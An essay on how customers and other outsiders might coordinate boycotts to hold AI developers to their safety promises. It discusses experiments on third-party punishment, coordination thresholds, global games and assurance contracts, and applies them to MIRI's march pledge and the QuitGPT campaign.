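A rival developer is like an observer who profits from punishment, because it gains the customers that the target loses. Its enthusiasm for sanctions is therefore poor evidence that it disapproves of the target's conduct. A shareholder in the target, or a business that relies on its model, is closer to an observer who loses money when the wrongdoer does, and will tend to be lenient.

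### How punishment looks to others

A boycott may influence people other than its target, including rival developers who are deciding whether to cut the same corners. Chen, Zeng and Ma tested whether it matters who does the punishing. They told 122 Chinese students about a player in a dictator game who had given away only 20 of his 100 points and then received a message calling him selfish. Half learned that the message came from the recipient, and half that it came from an uninvolved observer. The students then played the game themselves with no risk of punishment.

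| Average number of points out of 100 | After a victim's rebuke | After an outsider's rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| What students thought others would give | 25.6 | 29.3 |
| What students thought others would approve of | 28.0 | 31.9 |
| What students gave | 31.5 | 37.1 |

In a second experiment, 120 students learned either that most victims or that most outsiders had paid to punish an unfair split. Each student then divided ten lottery tickets. Those told about outsiders gave away 4.6 tickets on average, against 4.1 for those told about victims. In both experiments, how much students gave was related to their beliefs about what other people do, but their beliefs about what other people approve of did not reliably predict it.

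Chen, Zeng and Ma think that people see punishment by a victim as self-interested, but take punishment by an outsider as a sign that the behaviour is rare and unacceptable. They cite earlier work in which this signal disappeared if the outsiders profited from punishing. A boycott funded by a rival developer could lose much of its force for the same reason.

The effect is fairly small. An outsider's rebuke worked better than a victim's, but neither experiment included a group that heard of no punishment, so the results can't show how much either rebuke achieved. Students sharing a few yuan may also be easier to influence than a company with billions at stake. But if developers respond to what they believe their competitors are doing, outsiders could affect the industry even when they fail to make one company's breach unprofitable.

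Punishment by outsiders can also make people more trusting. Charness, Cobo-Reyes and Jiménez (2007) studied a game in which one player sends money to another and relies on him to return a fair share. Players sent significantly more when an uninvolved person could punish the recipient for being selfish.

### From a game to a boycott

If outsiders boycotted developers as readily as observers punish unfair players in dictator-game experiments, developers would have reason to worry. Around 60% of Fehr and Fischbacher's observers punished a player who divided money unfairly. In the earlier example, deterring a developer required about 8% of unharmed customers to boycott, or about 39% after allowing for leakage and unnoticed breaches. If 60% of customers would punish in the laboratory, roughly one in seven of them would have to act outside it to reach 8%, and about two in three to reach 39%.

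The higher figure looks unattainable, because punishing a company is much less efficient than punishing a dictator. Observers in most of these games could destroy three points by spending one. Suppose a customer pays $20 for a subscription that is worth $40 to her. If she cancels, she loses $20 of value, and the developer loses at most $20 of revenue and a smaller amount of profit. She gives up at least three times as much as the observer did to cause the same damage. A customer who can switch to an equally good rival gives up far less, so the laboratory results are a better guide to boycotts of a single developer than to boycotts of AI as a whole.

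This also affects what happens when every developer behaves badly. Bone and colleagues' observers did not excuse defectors for being in the majority, but they paid the same to punish three people as to punish one. A customer who wants to punish every leading developer has to go without all their products.

Risk is a bigger obstacle, because it may have no identifiable victim. In all of these games somebody ended up with less money, and the observer knew who was responsible. OpenAI's missing risk tiers harmed no identifiable person. Fehr and Fischbacher point out that norms of this kind depend on outsiders, since there is no victim to enforce them, but they did not test one. The closest comparison in their data may be the case where both players defected, so nobody who had behaved well lost out. The share of observers who punished was 21% in that case, down from 46% when only one player defected.

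People's concern also grows little with the number of victims. Robertson and colleagues describe research in which people would donate about as much to help 2,000 victims as to help 200,000, and felt more for one victim than for a group. The possible victims of a future AI accident are numerous, unknown and perhaps not yet born. A broken promise is probably easier to punish than a risk of disaster, because it has already happened and can be shown to be the developer's choice.

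The other large difference is that the observer in the game acts alone, and knows that if she doesn't punish the dictator, nobody will. A chatbot user who only wants the developer to suffer for what it did can leave the punishing to millions of others.

But the desire to punish may also make pivotality less of a problem. Anna, the customer in the earlier example, was very unlikely to decide whether a boycott succeeded. The observers who punished in secret paid for something that did not depend on changing anyone's behaviour. If Anna feels as they did, she gets part of what she wants as soon as she stops paying the developer her $20, whether or not anyone joins her.

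## How scattered people come to act at the same time

Some customers may stop paying a developer regardless of what others do. Many more might give up a useful service if enough others did the same, but not for a boycott that would fail. They want to take part in a boycott that works, so they are not free riding. They may still do nothing, because before acting each of them needs to expect the others to treat the same conduct as a breach and respond at the same time.

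Suppose Anna and Ben each read that an AI developer has skipped a promised safety test, and each would cancel their subscription if the other did. Anna doesn't know whether Ben has seen the news. Even if she learns that he has, she may wonder whether he knows that she has seen it too, because he won't cancel if he expects her to stay. If they hear the news together, this doubt disappears because the news becomes common knowledge: everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A million subscribers can't gather in one room, but viewers of a televised hearing know that many others are watching, so the hearing may lead more of them to cancel than a million private emails with the same content would.

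### The group that the ruler leaves alone

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) describes the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem of this kind. A ruler can wrong one group and stay in power if the other groups do nothing, so the unharmed groups have to join in to stop him. Weingast thought the differences between the groups make this hard to arrange without some central direction.

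*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) tested the idea in a laboratory game with a leader and two responders. When the leader robs a responder, she loses 6 and he gains 3, because the robbery destroys the other half. He can rob both responders, or rob one and give the other 1 of his 3 to buy her support. The robbery fails only if both responders pay to challenge him.

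If the leader robs both responders, they gain by challenging him together, but one who challenges alone ends up worse off and achieves nothing. If he robs only one, the other benefits. A selfish beneficiary keeps quiet, and the victim, who expects this, keeps quiet too. A beneficiary who dislikes what the leader did may be willing to challenge him, but only if she thinks the victim will as well. The willingness to punish on behalf of others therefore turns a free-rider problem into a coordination problem, which is easier to solve, though people can still fail to solve it.

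Weingast expected repeated play to help responders, because they could base their support for each other on past conduct. Cason and Mui found that leaders also acted on past conduct, targeting beneficiaries who had challenged them earlier. Even in repeated games, leaders robbed one responder and paid off the other at least half the time. Beneficiaries resisted significantly more often when the experimenters reshuffled the responders' labels every round, so that the leader could not tell who had challenged him.

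Talking helped more. In an earlier version of the game that people played only once, Cason and Mui found that leaders robbed neither responder in 7% of cases when the responders could not communicate and in 25–37% when they could, even though their messages were not binding. In the repeated games, the beneficiary's message mattered most, and stated intentions coordinated resistance better than the record of past resistance did. But leaders who could read the messages used them to choose whom to rob. Cason and Mui later replaced each player with a group and found the same rates of resistance and robbery, which is mildly encouraging for efforts to coordinate organisations.

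A developer that offers discounts to customers who are thinking of leaving is paying off the beneficiaries. These results suggest that its critics should get unharmed customers to announce their plans, and should hide the names of participants the developer could punish. However, a crowd of strangers can't exchange messages as two students can, and they may not agree that the developer has done any harm, whereas the students could agree that a robbery had taken place.

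### One definition of a breach

Customers often disagree about what counts as a breach. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) models this problem. In the model, two buyers pay a seller in advance, and the seller can sometimes save money by delivering less than one of them expected. Each buyer judges deliveries by a private standard that the other cannot reproduce. For instance, a factory that keeps no stock may consider a one-day delay a serious wrong when most buyers would hardly notice it. The buyers can punish the seller only by not buying for one period.

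The seller charges a price P, delivery costs him c, and he gives next period's profit a weight of δ. Cheating a buyer saves him c but loses him δ(P − c) for each buyer who then stays away. If P is 100, c is 55 and δ is 0.9, he saves 55 by cheating. He still cheats if only his victim stays away, because he loses just 40.5, but the loss of 81 when both buyers stay away deters him.

The buyers cannot make this threat if neither knows what the other regards as wrong. A victim can't solve this by announcing that the seller has wronged her, because he can't avoid the conduct she objects to if he can't predict her complaints. Hadfield and Weingast's solution is an institution that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not but cannot punish anyone. It could be a supreme court, or village elders who state the local customs. Once everyone can predict its verdicts, the buyers know when to boycott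 and the seller knows what to avoid.

A buyer also needs a reason to boycott over a wrong to somebody else. In the model, she does it to show that she still finds the classification worth defending. If she keeps buying, the other buyer and the seller conclude that the arrangement is over, and she loses its protection. The public classification therefore has to agree with her private standard often enough to make boycotting worthwhile for her. Hadfield and Weingast derive most of the classification's other properties from the need to keep both buyers willing to take part.

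| Property of the classification | Why boycotters need it |
|---|---|
| Clear, with a single answer | Otherwise nobody can tell whether an absentee has given up on the arrangement or has just judged the case differently |
| General | No list can foresee every case, so people must be able to predict verdicts on new ones |
| Stable | A boycott today protects people later only if the same conduct still counts as wrong |
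| Announced in advance, and applied as announced | The target can't avoid conduct that it learns is wrong only afterwards |
| Relevant to everyone whose help the boycott needs | People won't make sacrifices for rules that ignore wrongs to them |
| Impersonal and neutral | Verdicts that depend on who is judging are hard to predict |
| Public and open to argument | People can see how the rules would treat circumstances that only they know about |

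Clarity usually requires a single body that settles doubtful cases, which Hadfield and Weingast call an authoritative steward. The dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers has had no such body, so a customer who has read neither the law nor the policy can't predict which side other customers will believe.

The rules need to be relevant only to the people whose participation is needed to deter violations. If a boycott by wealthy buyers is enough to deter the seller, the rules can ignore poor buyers. A classification could likewise protect a developer's paying customers and neglect people who have no leverage over the developer.

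The model is better at explaining how willing people coordinate than why outsiders would be willing to act. Suppose the goods are worth 150 to a buyer, and the seller would cheat her 20% of the time if nothing deterred him. She loses 20 on average by missing one purchase, and lasting protection from cheating would be worth up to 270 to her. If he would cheat her only 2% of the time, she loses 47 by missing a purchase, and protection is worth at most 27. Most chatbot users are closer to the second case. There are also far more than two chatbot users, so nobody would conclude that a boycott was over because one user didn't take part.

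### How a crowd starts and stalls

People who agree about a breach may still wait for others to act first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this in 1978 by giving each person a threshold, the number of others they must see acting before they join. In his example, a crowd of 100 has one person with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 acts alone, the person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 take part.

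If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the first person would still act, but nobody would join. Everyone else would be waiting to see at least two participants, so the crowd would have one participant instead of 100. An opinion survey would probably not detect the difference between the two crowds.

Disagreement about what counts as a breach can stop the chain in the same way. Anyone who doesn't regard the developer's conduct as a breach stays out, and everyone with a higher threshold then stays out too, because too few people have acted to meet their thresholds. If each of the original 100 people has a 95% chance of regarding the conduct as a breach, about 19 act on average, and the chance that all 100 do is 0.6%. At 99%, the average is about 63 and the chance that all 100 act is 37%.

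The chain is this fragile because each step depends on a single person. If ten people would start without waiting for anyone, and the other 90 had thresholds from 1 to 90, everyone would act even if the person with threshold 1 changed to threshold 2. A few people who will certainly go first can therefore matter more than many sympathisers. The others must also know that these people have acted. People don't see strangers cancel subscriptions, so organisers have to publish a count that people believe, or collect pledges that take effect only when enough people have signed.

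### Private doubt and public signals

When people must decide at the same time, they can only guess what the others will do. Economists study such guesses with models called global games, which Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin used to explain speculative attacks on currencies. In these models, each player has slightly inaccurate private information about how much participation is needed for success.

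In a simple example, each customer loses $20 by cancelling and gets satisfaction worth $25 from taking part in a boycott that succeeds. Only participants get the satisfaction, so free riding doesn't arise. When everyone knows for certain that success requires 30% of customers, all will cancel if they expect the others to, and none will if they don't.

A little private doubt removes this freedom. A customer whose information leaves her just undecided can't tell whether the others are slightly more or slightly less optimistic than she is. When this doubt is very small, she should treat every turnout from zero to 100% as equally likely. Cancelling is worthwhile for her only if the chance of success is above 80% ($20 divided by $25), so the boycott succeeds only if it needs less than 20% of customers. One that needs 30% will fail, even though every customer would gladly join one that worked.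 If cancelling cost $5, a boycott that needed less than 80% would succeed.

Small changes near the borderline can therefore have very large effects. *Missing Discussions* (Gitmez, Robinson and Shadmehr, 2024) presents a related model of revolt. In the limiting case, almost everyone rebels if the general cost of rebelling is below a threshold, and almost no one does if it is above. The target's supporters can move the borderline too. *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability* (Tyson and Smith, 2016) models a regime whose supporters also coordinate, which makes it harder to overthrow. Loyal customers or investors could protect a developer in the same way.

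People give public information extra weight in these games because they know that others have seen it too. Suppose a published report estimates that a boycott needs 30% of customers, while Anna's equally reliable private information suggests 50%. Her best estimate is 40%. The other customers have read the same report, and she expects their private information to centre on 40%, so she thinks their estimates average 35%. By the same reasoning, she thinks they expect one another's estimates to average 32.5%. The more her decision depends on what other people expect, the closer she moves to the published figure, although it is no more reliable than her own.

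If public information is precise enough, a boycott can again either succeed or fail. A trusted announcement can get everyone to join at once, but a widely read story that the boycott is failing can just as effectively keep everyone from joining.

### Learning from rules that hardly matter

People will rely on a public rule only if they expect others to enforce it, and serious breaches may be too rare to show whether others will. Seeing people enforce trivial rules might provide that evidence. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule silly if obeying it brings nobody else a direct material benefit. A dress code is silly in this sense, while a speed limit is important.

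In one simulation, groups of 100 agents met in pairs. At each meeting, one agent was a potential victim and the other a bystander, and a third party obeyed the rule only if the bystander was a punisher, the type of agent who punishes violations. Under an important rule, the victim gained 1 if the third party obeyed and lost 1 otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim gained and lost nothing, but the agents learned whether the bystander was a punisher. Punishers lost a little at every meeting by signalling their type. Agents could leave the group permanently, and staying was worthwhile only if more than half of the members were punishers.

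When 60% of the members were punishers and everyone was confident of this, silly rules were only a burden, and groups with many of them shrank or collapsed more often. But when agents were unsure how many punishers there were and signalling took little effort, about 75% of groups in which nine out of ten rules were silly survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When the true share of punishers was only 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was the right outcome because membership was no longer worthwhile.

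In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) used agents that had to learn everything by trial and error, including how to punish. Eight agents at a time gathered berries on a grid, and one of the 24 kinds of berry was poisonous. After 100 time steps, the poison cut the value of each later berry from 4 points to 1. An agent could also give up 20 points to fire a beam that took 35 points from whichever agent it hit.

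In some populations, eating the poisonous berry changed the colour in which other agents saw the eater, and an agent that hit a marked eater received 35 points, a net gain of 15. In others, eating a harmless berry had this effect too. Without any taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. Populations with both taboos avoided it better than those with only the useful one, and once they had learned to punish accurately, they did not go back to hitting innocent agents, as some of the others did. But the second taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training, because punishing agents for eating a harmless berry also reduced the reward.

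Neither experiment shows that trivial rules make people willing to punish. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fixed in advance which agents were punishers. Köster and colleagues supplied the rules, made every violation visible and rewarded the agents that enforced them, whereas outsiders who boycott a developer usually lose something by doing so. The poison in their experiment also harmed only the agent that ate it.

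Frequent, easily produced evidence about enforcement may be valuable here too. A missing risk tier may do little harm in itself, but developers and customers learn something from the response about what would happen after a worse breach. A full boycott over every late document would be far too burdensome. People who have promised to boycott over serious breaches could instead sign a public rebuke, which would take little effort and show whether they were still paying attention.

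### Choosing a trigger

A campaign against a developer needs a trigger that outsiders can check, and that they know other people can check. Whether they can check it depends as much on what the developer discloses as on how carefully the trigger is worded. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that governments, the public and most academics know little about how developers build their models, or how the models behave, beyond what the companies choose to tell them.

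| Trigger | What outsiders can check | What they may still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A breached written promise | The text and, if the developer promised to publish something, whether it did | Whether an exception or a vague term covers the case |
| A numerical capability threshold | A published score, if independent testers can repeat the test | Whether the test measures the danger, and whether it drew out the model's full ability |
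| A reported incident | That something happened, if a victim or an investigator confirms it | The cause, the seriousness and the developer's share of the blame |
| A general charge of recklessness | Very little | Almost everything, including what counts as reckless |

A promise to publish something by a certain date is probably the easiest to check, because anyone can look for the document. A promise to test a model carefully is much harder to check, because the public can't watch the test.

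A numerical threshold can be hard to apply. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even applying a speed limit may depend on whether visibility was poor or children were nearby. A model's score can depend on the tools it has and how many attempts it gets, and the developer may be the only one able to run the test before release. Reaching a score also isn't wrong in itself, so it may not make people angry enough to punish the developer. A threshold works better as part of a promise to stop at that score, and developers might agree to pause in this way.

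Incidents can have identifiable victims, which makes people more willing to punish. But people can respond to an incident only after the harm is done, and investigators may take months to establish who was responsible. By then there may be no obvious moment to act.

Marcus's call for a boycott rests on an accusation of recklessness, which can cover conduct that no one foresaw and unite people with different grievances. But a customer who agrees with him still has no reason to expect everyone else to cancel on any particular day.

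Governments could create a much clearer trigger. In 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of the most advanced models. Developers would have to disclose the tests they had run and the risks they knew of, and commercial buyers would face penalties if they failed to check that a model was registered. If the government suspended a registration, every buyer would get the same signal at once. Because the disclosures would be confidential, buyers could check a model's status but would have to trust the registry's reasons for it. The government would also have to be willing to suspend registrations.

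### Conduct just inside the line

With a precise trigger, the developer also knows how far it can go. If a boycott begins when a model scores 50 on a test of dangerous abilities, the developer can release one that scores 49, or test the model without a tool that would have raised its score to 55. Boycotting developers for broken promises has a similar weakness, because a developer that writes its own safety policy, as California's law allows, may promise less after seeing a rival boycotted this way.

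Organisers can partly allow for developers stopping just short of the threshold by setting it well below the level at which harm begins. If the danger begins at 70, a developer that stops at 49 has made a real concession. This does not help when a developer makes its model more dangerous without raising the score. For such cases, organisers could add a general rule that any attempt to evade the threshold counts as a breach, and name a neutral body to apply it. Some ambiguity would return, but mostly in cases near the threshold, and the neutral body would have the authority to settle them.

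A vague standard is a poor alternative, because a developer has little to fear if people don't apply it together. In Granovetter's crowd of 100, an accusation that each person has a 50% chance of accepting brings out one participant on average. It is harder to stop developers from retreating to weaker promises. Organisers could treat a refusal to promise as a breach, but they would then have to say what the developer should have promised, and their supporters may not agree on that.

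## Pledges that take effect only if enough others join

Many customers might cancel if enough others did, but none wants to go first. An organiser can ask each of them to promise to cancel once 100,000 people have made the same promise. If too few people sign, nobody has to cancel. Economists call this an assurance contract. *Gaining Assurances* (Lee, 2012) describes similar guarantees in business, including at the discount site Groupon, where a customer's refund depends on what other customers do.

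A conditional pledge helps people who want to take part in a boycott that works. In the earlier example, a customer lost $20 by cancelling and got $25 of satisfaction from taking part in a successful boycott, but a little doubt about whether others would join could keep her out. With a conditional pledge, she gains $5 if enough people sign and loses nothing if they don't, so she can sign without guessing what anyone else will do.

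*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) gives the example of a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. The mayor can reassure willing helpers by promising to start work only if enough people turn up to finish it. But anyone happy to let the others build it will still stay at home.

The mayor could stop free riding by requiring everyone to sign, but then one refusal would leave the town to flood. People may also fail to sign because they expect someone else not to, which would make even a walk to the town hall a wasted effort.

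### A bonus for signing a pledge that fails

Tabarrok's solution is the dominant assurance contract: if the pledge falls short, the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who signed. Suppose cancelling costs $20, the bonus is $2, and success is worth $30 to Clara and $5 to Anna, the outsider from the earlier examples.

| How many others sign | Clara signs | Clara doesn't sign | Anna signs | Anna doesn't sign |
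|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few, even with her | $2 | $0 | $2 | $0 |
| Exactly one too few without her | $10 | $0 | −$15 | $0 |
| Enough without her | $10 | $30 | −$15 | $5 |

If the pledge needs the signature of every person the organiser asks, nobody can be in the last row. Clara then does better by signing no matter what the others do, so signing is her dominant strategy. If everyone is like Clara, they all sign and the organiser never has to pay the bonus. The bonus can be very small, as long as it is worth more than the trouble of signing.

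In a similar case, a donor pays $80 towards a public good worth $100 to him. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) describes this as a win-win that solves the public good problem, but that is true only if he gets nothing when he refuses to donate. A boycott can't require every customer to join, so the last row may well apply to Clara, who would then gain $20 by leaving the boycott to others.

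If a pledge needs 100,000 signers to take effect, then in theory exactly 100,000 of a million customers could sign it while the other 900,000 benefit without signing. Each signer would keep to the pledge because it would fail without her. But a million strangers have no way to settle which 100,000 of them should sign.

Clara has to guess instead, and her signature is very unlikely to decide the outcome. If she ignores that small chance, signing gains her $2 if the boycott fails and costs her $20 if it succeeds. She should therefore sign only if she thinks the boycott has less than about a 9% chance of succeeding. A small bonus like this attracts people only if they expect the boycott to fail.

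With a $20 bonus, signing would be worthwhile for her if the chance of success were 50% or less. Tabarrok gets a similar result for large groups in which people's values are private and spread evenly from zero to some maximum. A profit-maximising organiser offers a bonus about as large as the price of taking part, and succeeds about half the time. If a boycott with a $20 bonus fell one signature short of 100,000, its organiser would owe almost $2 million.

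Anna's case is worse, because she wants the bonus but would lose money if her signature made the boycott happen. Tabarrok shows that if everyone is like her, one person fewer than the required number signs and the pledge fails. With a $2 bonus, the organiser would pay about $200,000 to people who never wanted to cancel. A commenter on *Alex Tabarrok advocates for crowdfunding systems* similarly worried that people would back harmful projects in the hope that the projects would fail and pay out.

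The pledge protects Anna from cancelling for nothing, but she still has to give up $20 if it succeeds. If switching to an equally good rival cost her only $3, she would gain $2 by signing when her signature was decisive. When it was not, she would need a moral reason to take part, or credit from her friends, worth more than $3 to her. If taking part cost her $20, those motives would have to be worth more than $20.

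### Choosing exactly enough people

A lottery can remove some of the temptation to free ride. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) analyses an organisation that first asks its members for volunteers. If too few volunteer, nobody acts. If more than enough do, the organisation picks exactly the required number at random. Everyone picked knows that the effort will fail without her, so Clara, if picked, would keep her promise and gain $10. Anna would still refuse, because she would lose $15.

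People can still avoid the draw by not volunteering, and this becomes a bigger problem as the group grows. Battaglini and Palfrey assume that everyone values success equally but has a different, private cost of acting. In their model, success becomes almost certain in very large groups only if the number of people needed grows more slowly than the group's size to the power of two thirds. If the group becomes 1,000 times larger, the number needed must grow less than 100-fold. If the number needed grows faster than this, as in a boycott that always needs 10% of customers, the chance of success tends towards zero.

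The lottery still does much better than no organisation, and Battaglini and Palfrey think it can work for groups of thousands. They are pessimistic about groups of tens of millions, which they think need an authority that can compel people to contribute. A lottery might therefore suit a company's engineers better than a chatbot's users. The lottery also leaves no margin for broken promises, so an organiser would have to draw some spare participants, which would make each participant a little less necessary.

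### Refunds and bonuses in the laboratory

Experiments confirm that people contribute more when they get their contribution back if the effort fails. Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, put Canadian students in groups of ten and gave each student 10 tokens a round. Each student decided privately how many to contribute. If the group's contributions reached a threshold, every member received the same reward, including those who had contributed nothing. If they fell short, some groups got their contributed tokens back and others lost them.

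Refunds mattered most when the threshold was high. Among groups that needed 75 of their 100 tokens and had no refund, one with a reward of 22.5 tokens per member never succeeded in 25 rounds, and one with a reward of 32.5 succeeded four times. With a refund, groups with the same rewards succeeded ten and nine times, respectively. By the last round, none of the three groups without a refund contributed more than 10 tokens in total, while the four groups with a refund still offered between 68 and 75.

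Those offers often fell just short. Two groups with a refund and a reward of 10 tokens offered 72 and 67 tokens on average, but reached the threshold of 75 in only two and three rounds respectively. The refund kept people from giving up, but they still seem to have relied on one another to contribute the last few tokens. Only one or two groups played each combination of reward and refund at this threshold, so the figures are rough.

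Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas tested bonuses as well as refunds in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (2021). Ten students at a time had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student was told privately how much the project was worth to them, a random amount from 20 to 100. They could watch the total rise and pledge as often as they liked, but could not withdraw a pledge.

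| What contributors got if the campaign failed | Successful campaigns | Average shortfall in failed campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| A refund | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 86 |
| A refund and a 20% bonus | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 29 |
| A refund and a 20% bonus on pledges made in the first minute | 154 of 230 (67.0%) | 50 |

Both bonuses raised the success rate significantly. The difference between their effects could be due to chance, but the bonus for early pledges cost less because fewer pledges qualified for it. Cason and Zubrickas also found that bonuses helped when several projects competed for contributions, and that the gains outweighed the cost of the bonuses.

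We shouldn't expect the same improvement in a boycott by outsiders. In a group of ten, one person's pledge has a good chance of deciding the result. The students also had more to gain than Anna does. The project was worth 60 to the average student and an equal share of the cost was 30, whereas Anna would pay $20 for something worth $5 to her. And the experimenters collected every pledge automatically, which the organiser of a boycott can't do.

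Cadsby and Maynes found in experiments that groups contributed significantly more when members could give any part of their tokens than when they had to give all or nothing. Cancelling a subscription is all or nothing, so an organiser might get more support by also accepting pledges to move to a cheaper plan.

### A march that needs 100,000 people

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants an international pause on developing the most advanced AI. It asks people to pledge to march in Washington for a treaty banning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. The organisers will schedule the march only if 100,000 people pledge, according to *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They expect to give at least a month's notice and have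 set no deadline for reaching 100,000 pledges.

In early 2026, MIRI's page for pledges to march had 711 pledges. By the end of May it had 1,056, about 1% of the threshold, and another 1,896 people had asked for updates without promising to march. MIRI was still asking for pledges in August. Nobody can enforce the pledges, since signers give only their contact details.

MIRI had hardly promoted the page, so the low count doesn't show that the idea can't work. The page's designer explains in *Conditional Kickstarter for the Don't Build It March* that it was a low-effort experiment that MIRI might later decide to push. But asking for a real sacrifice probably also reduced the number of signers. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports that more than 50,000 people signed an open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, which committed them to nothing. That letter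 also had famous supporters, including five Nobel laureates, so the cost of a trip to Washington doesn't explain the whole difference.

Other people marched without waiting for a threshold. In July 2026 protesters walked through San Francisco from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) says he joined because he admired its precise demand that the head of every major laboratory promise to pause if the others do. He would not have joined a march against AI in general. *Michael Trazzi's Quick takes*, an organiser's notes on these protests, lists Soares, who co-wrote the book behind the 100,000-person pledge, among the speakers at an earlier protest, so even he did not wait for the pledge to reach its threshold.

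### A boycott in which each signer sets the terms

*OpenAI Boycott Revisit*, a forum post from around 2024, proposed a petition with a different condition. Everyone who signed would stop paying OpenAI, and each signer would choose what the company had to do before she started paying again. One option was for OpenAI to accept the demands of the Right to Warn letter, in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for the freedom to raise safety concerns. The author hoped that letting signers choose their own demands would unite people with different concerns.

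The author expected customers to lose little by joining the boycott, because OpenAI offered its latest model free and they could easily switch to Anthropic's Claude. The author also cites an estimate that $20 monthly subscriptions brought in most of OpenAI's revenue. But the post describes only a plan. The author was still looking for somewhere to host the petition, had no signatures to report, and gave no threshold or way to make signers keep their promises.

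Letting each signer choose a demand may bring in more people, but it gives the company less reason to meet any one demand. Suppose 100,000 OpenAI subscribers, each paying $20 a month, cancel and split equally among four demands. Meeting one demand would win back $500,000 a month, instead of the $2 million it would win back if all of them had made the same demand. OpenAI can meet the cheapest demand first and stop when the next one would cost more than the returning subscribers would bring in.

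The petition also doesn't help customers who are afraid of acting alone, because its condition determines when the boycott ends. Its organiser could fix this by having the boycott start only once enough customers have joined.

### Setting the terms of a pledge

The best threshold for a boycott is high enough to hurt the target but low enough to reach. Commenters on the march disagreed about where to set its threshold. Some wanted to begin with 10,000 people, and one pointed out that a large protest in Moscow in 2011 had led to a larger one. The designer replied that a march of 10,000 would take about as much work as one of 100,000, and would use up favours from famous people that the organisers could ask for only once. Another commenter said they would fly to Washington to join 100,000 people but not 10,000. A high threshold can make each pledge more attractive, but 90,000 willing people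 may achieve nothing if the threshold is 100,000.

Organisers could let each signer state her own minimum instead of setting a single number for everyone. In Granovetter's stalled crowd, 99 of the 100 people waited for others to act first. Such a pledge would get all 100 to act, because each person would have 99 companions and nobody needed more.

If the organiser keeps names secret until the threshold is met, signers whom the target could punish, such as its employees, are protected. They can then support one another, and each gets public credit for taking part. But secrecy makes it harder to recruit the early signers who persuade others. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas quote Benjamin Franklin's advice to fundraisers to begin with people who are sure to give, then show the list of donors to the undecided. A trusted third party could check the names and publish only the total.

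A running total can discourage people from pledging if it starts low. In Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas's refund-only campaigns, the successful ones had raised an average of 209 of the 300 dollars needed by the halfway point, while the failed ones had raised 129. Students seem to have taken a slow start as a sign that others were free riding. The march's designer thought people would start to take the march seriously at about 1,000 pledges, so organizers might do better to keep a count private until it reaches about that number.

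Verification is harder for a boycott than for a march, where people can at least see the crowd. One commenter had entered their details for the march twice, and QuitGPT's count of supporters included people who had only shared news of its boycott. A bonus makes weak verification more damaging. If Anna can collect $2 when the pledge fails and ignore her promise when it succeeds, she has a reason to sign even if she doesn't intend to keep it, so the organiser can't infer from her signature that she will.

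A deposit would make the promise more believable. Suppose each signer pays $25 and gets it back if the pledge misses its threshold or if she proves that she has cancelled. Once the threshold is met, she loses $20 by cancelling and $25 by breaking her word, so she cancels. However, many people would not trust a campaign with their money, and a deposit would put off the people who would sign most casually.

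An expiry date tells signers how long they are committed. One person who considered the march objected that even with 30 days' notice, fewer than half of all possible dates would suit them. A pledge left open for years will include signatures from people who have since moved, changed their minds or forgotten about it. A pledge with no expiry date also never officially fails, so it can never pay a bonus for failure.

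Deadlines can encourage people to put off signing. The students in Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas's experiment increasingly waited until the last seconds to see what others would do, and their success rate fell over time. A bonus for early signers can discourage this. If a pledge misses its deadline, the organiser still learns who was willing to sign, and Tabarrok suggests using that information to design a second contract. An organiser who had asked for 100,000 people and found 20,000 could offer those people a smaller action that needed only them.

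## Customers who withhold money or data

Activists started QuitGPT, the best-known boycott of an AI developer, in early February 2026. The campaign asked people to cancel ChatGPT and move to another chatbot immediately, rather than wait for pledges to reach a threshold. It attracted a lot of attention, but its effect on OpenAI is hard to measure.

### From a donation to a military contract

TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traces the campaign to public records showing that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Donald Trump. Organisers also objected that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement was screening job applicants' résumés with a tool built on an OpenAI model. Some users had more ordinary complaints, such as sponsored links in ChatGPT.

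OpenAI could do little to satisfy people who were angry about a donation already made. At the end of February the campaign took up a grievance that OpenAI could do more about. *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its models, and that OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks broke down. Anthropic had wanted legal guarantees that the military would not use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. According to Open Magazine's *'QuitGPT'*, the boycotters' main demand became a public, legally binding commitment from OpenAI not to help develop either.

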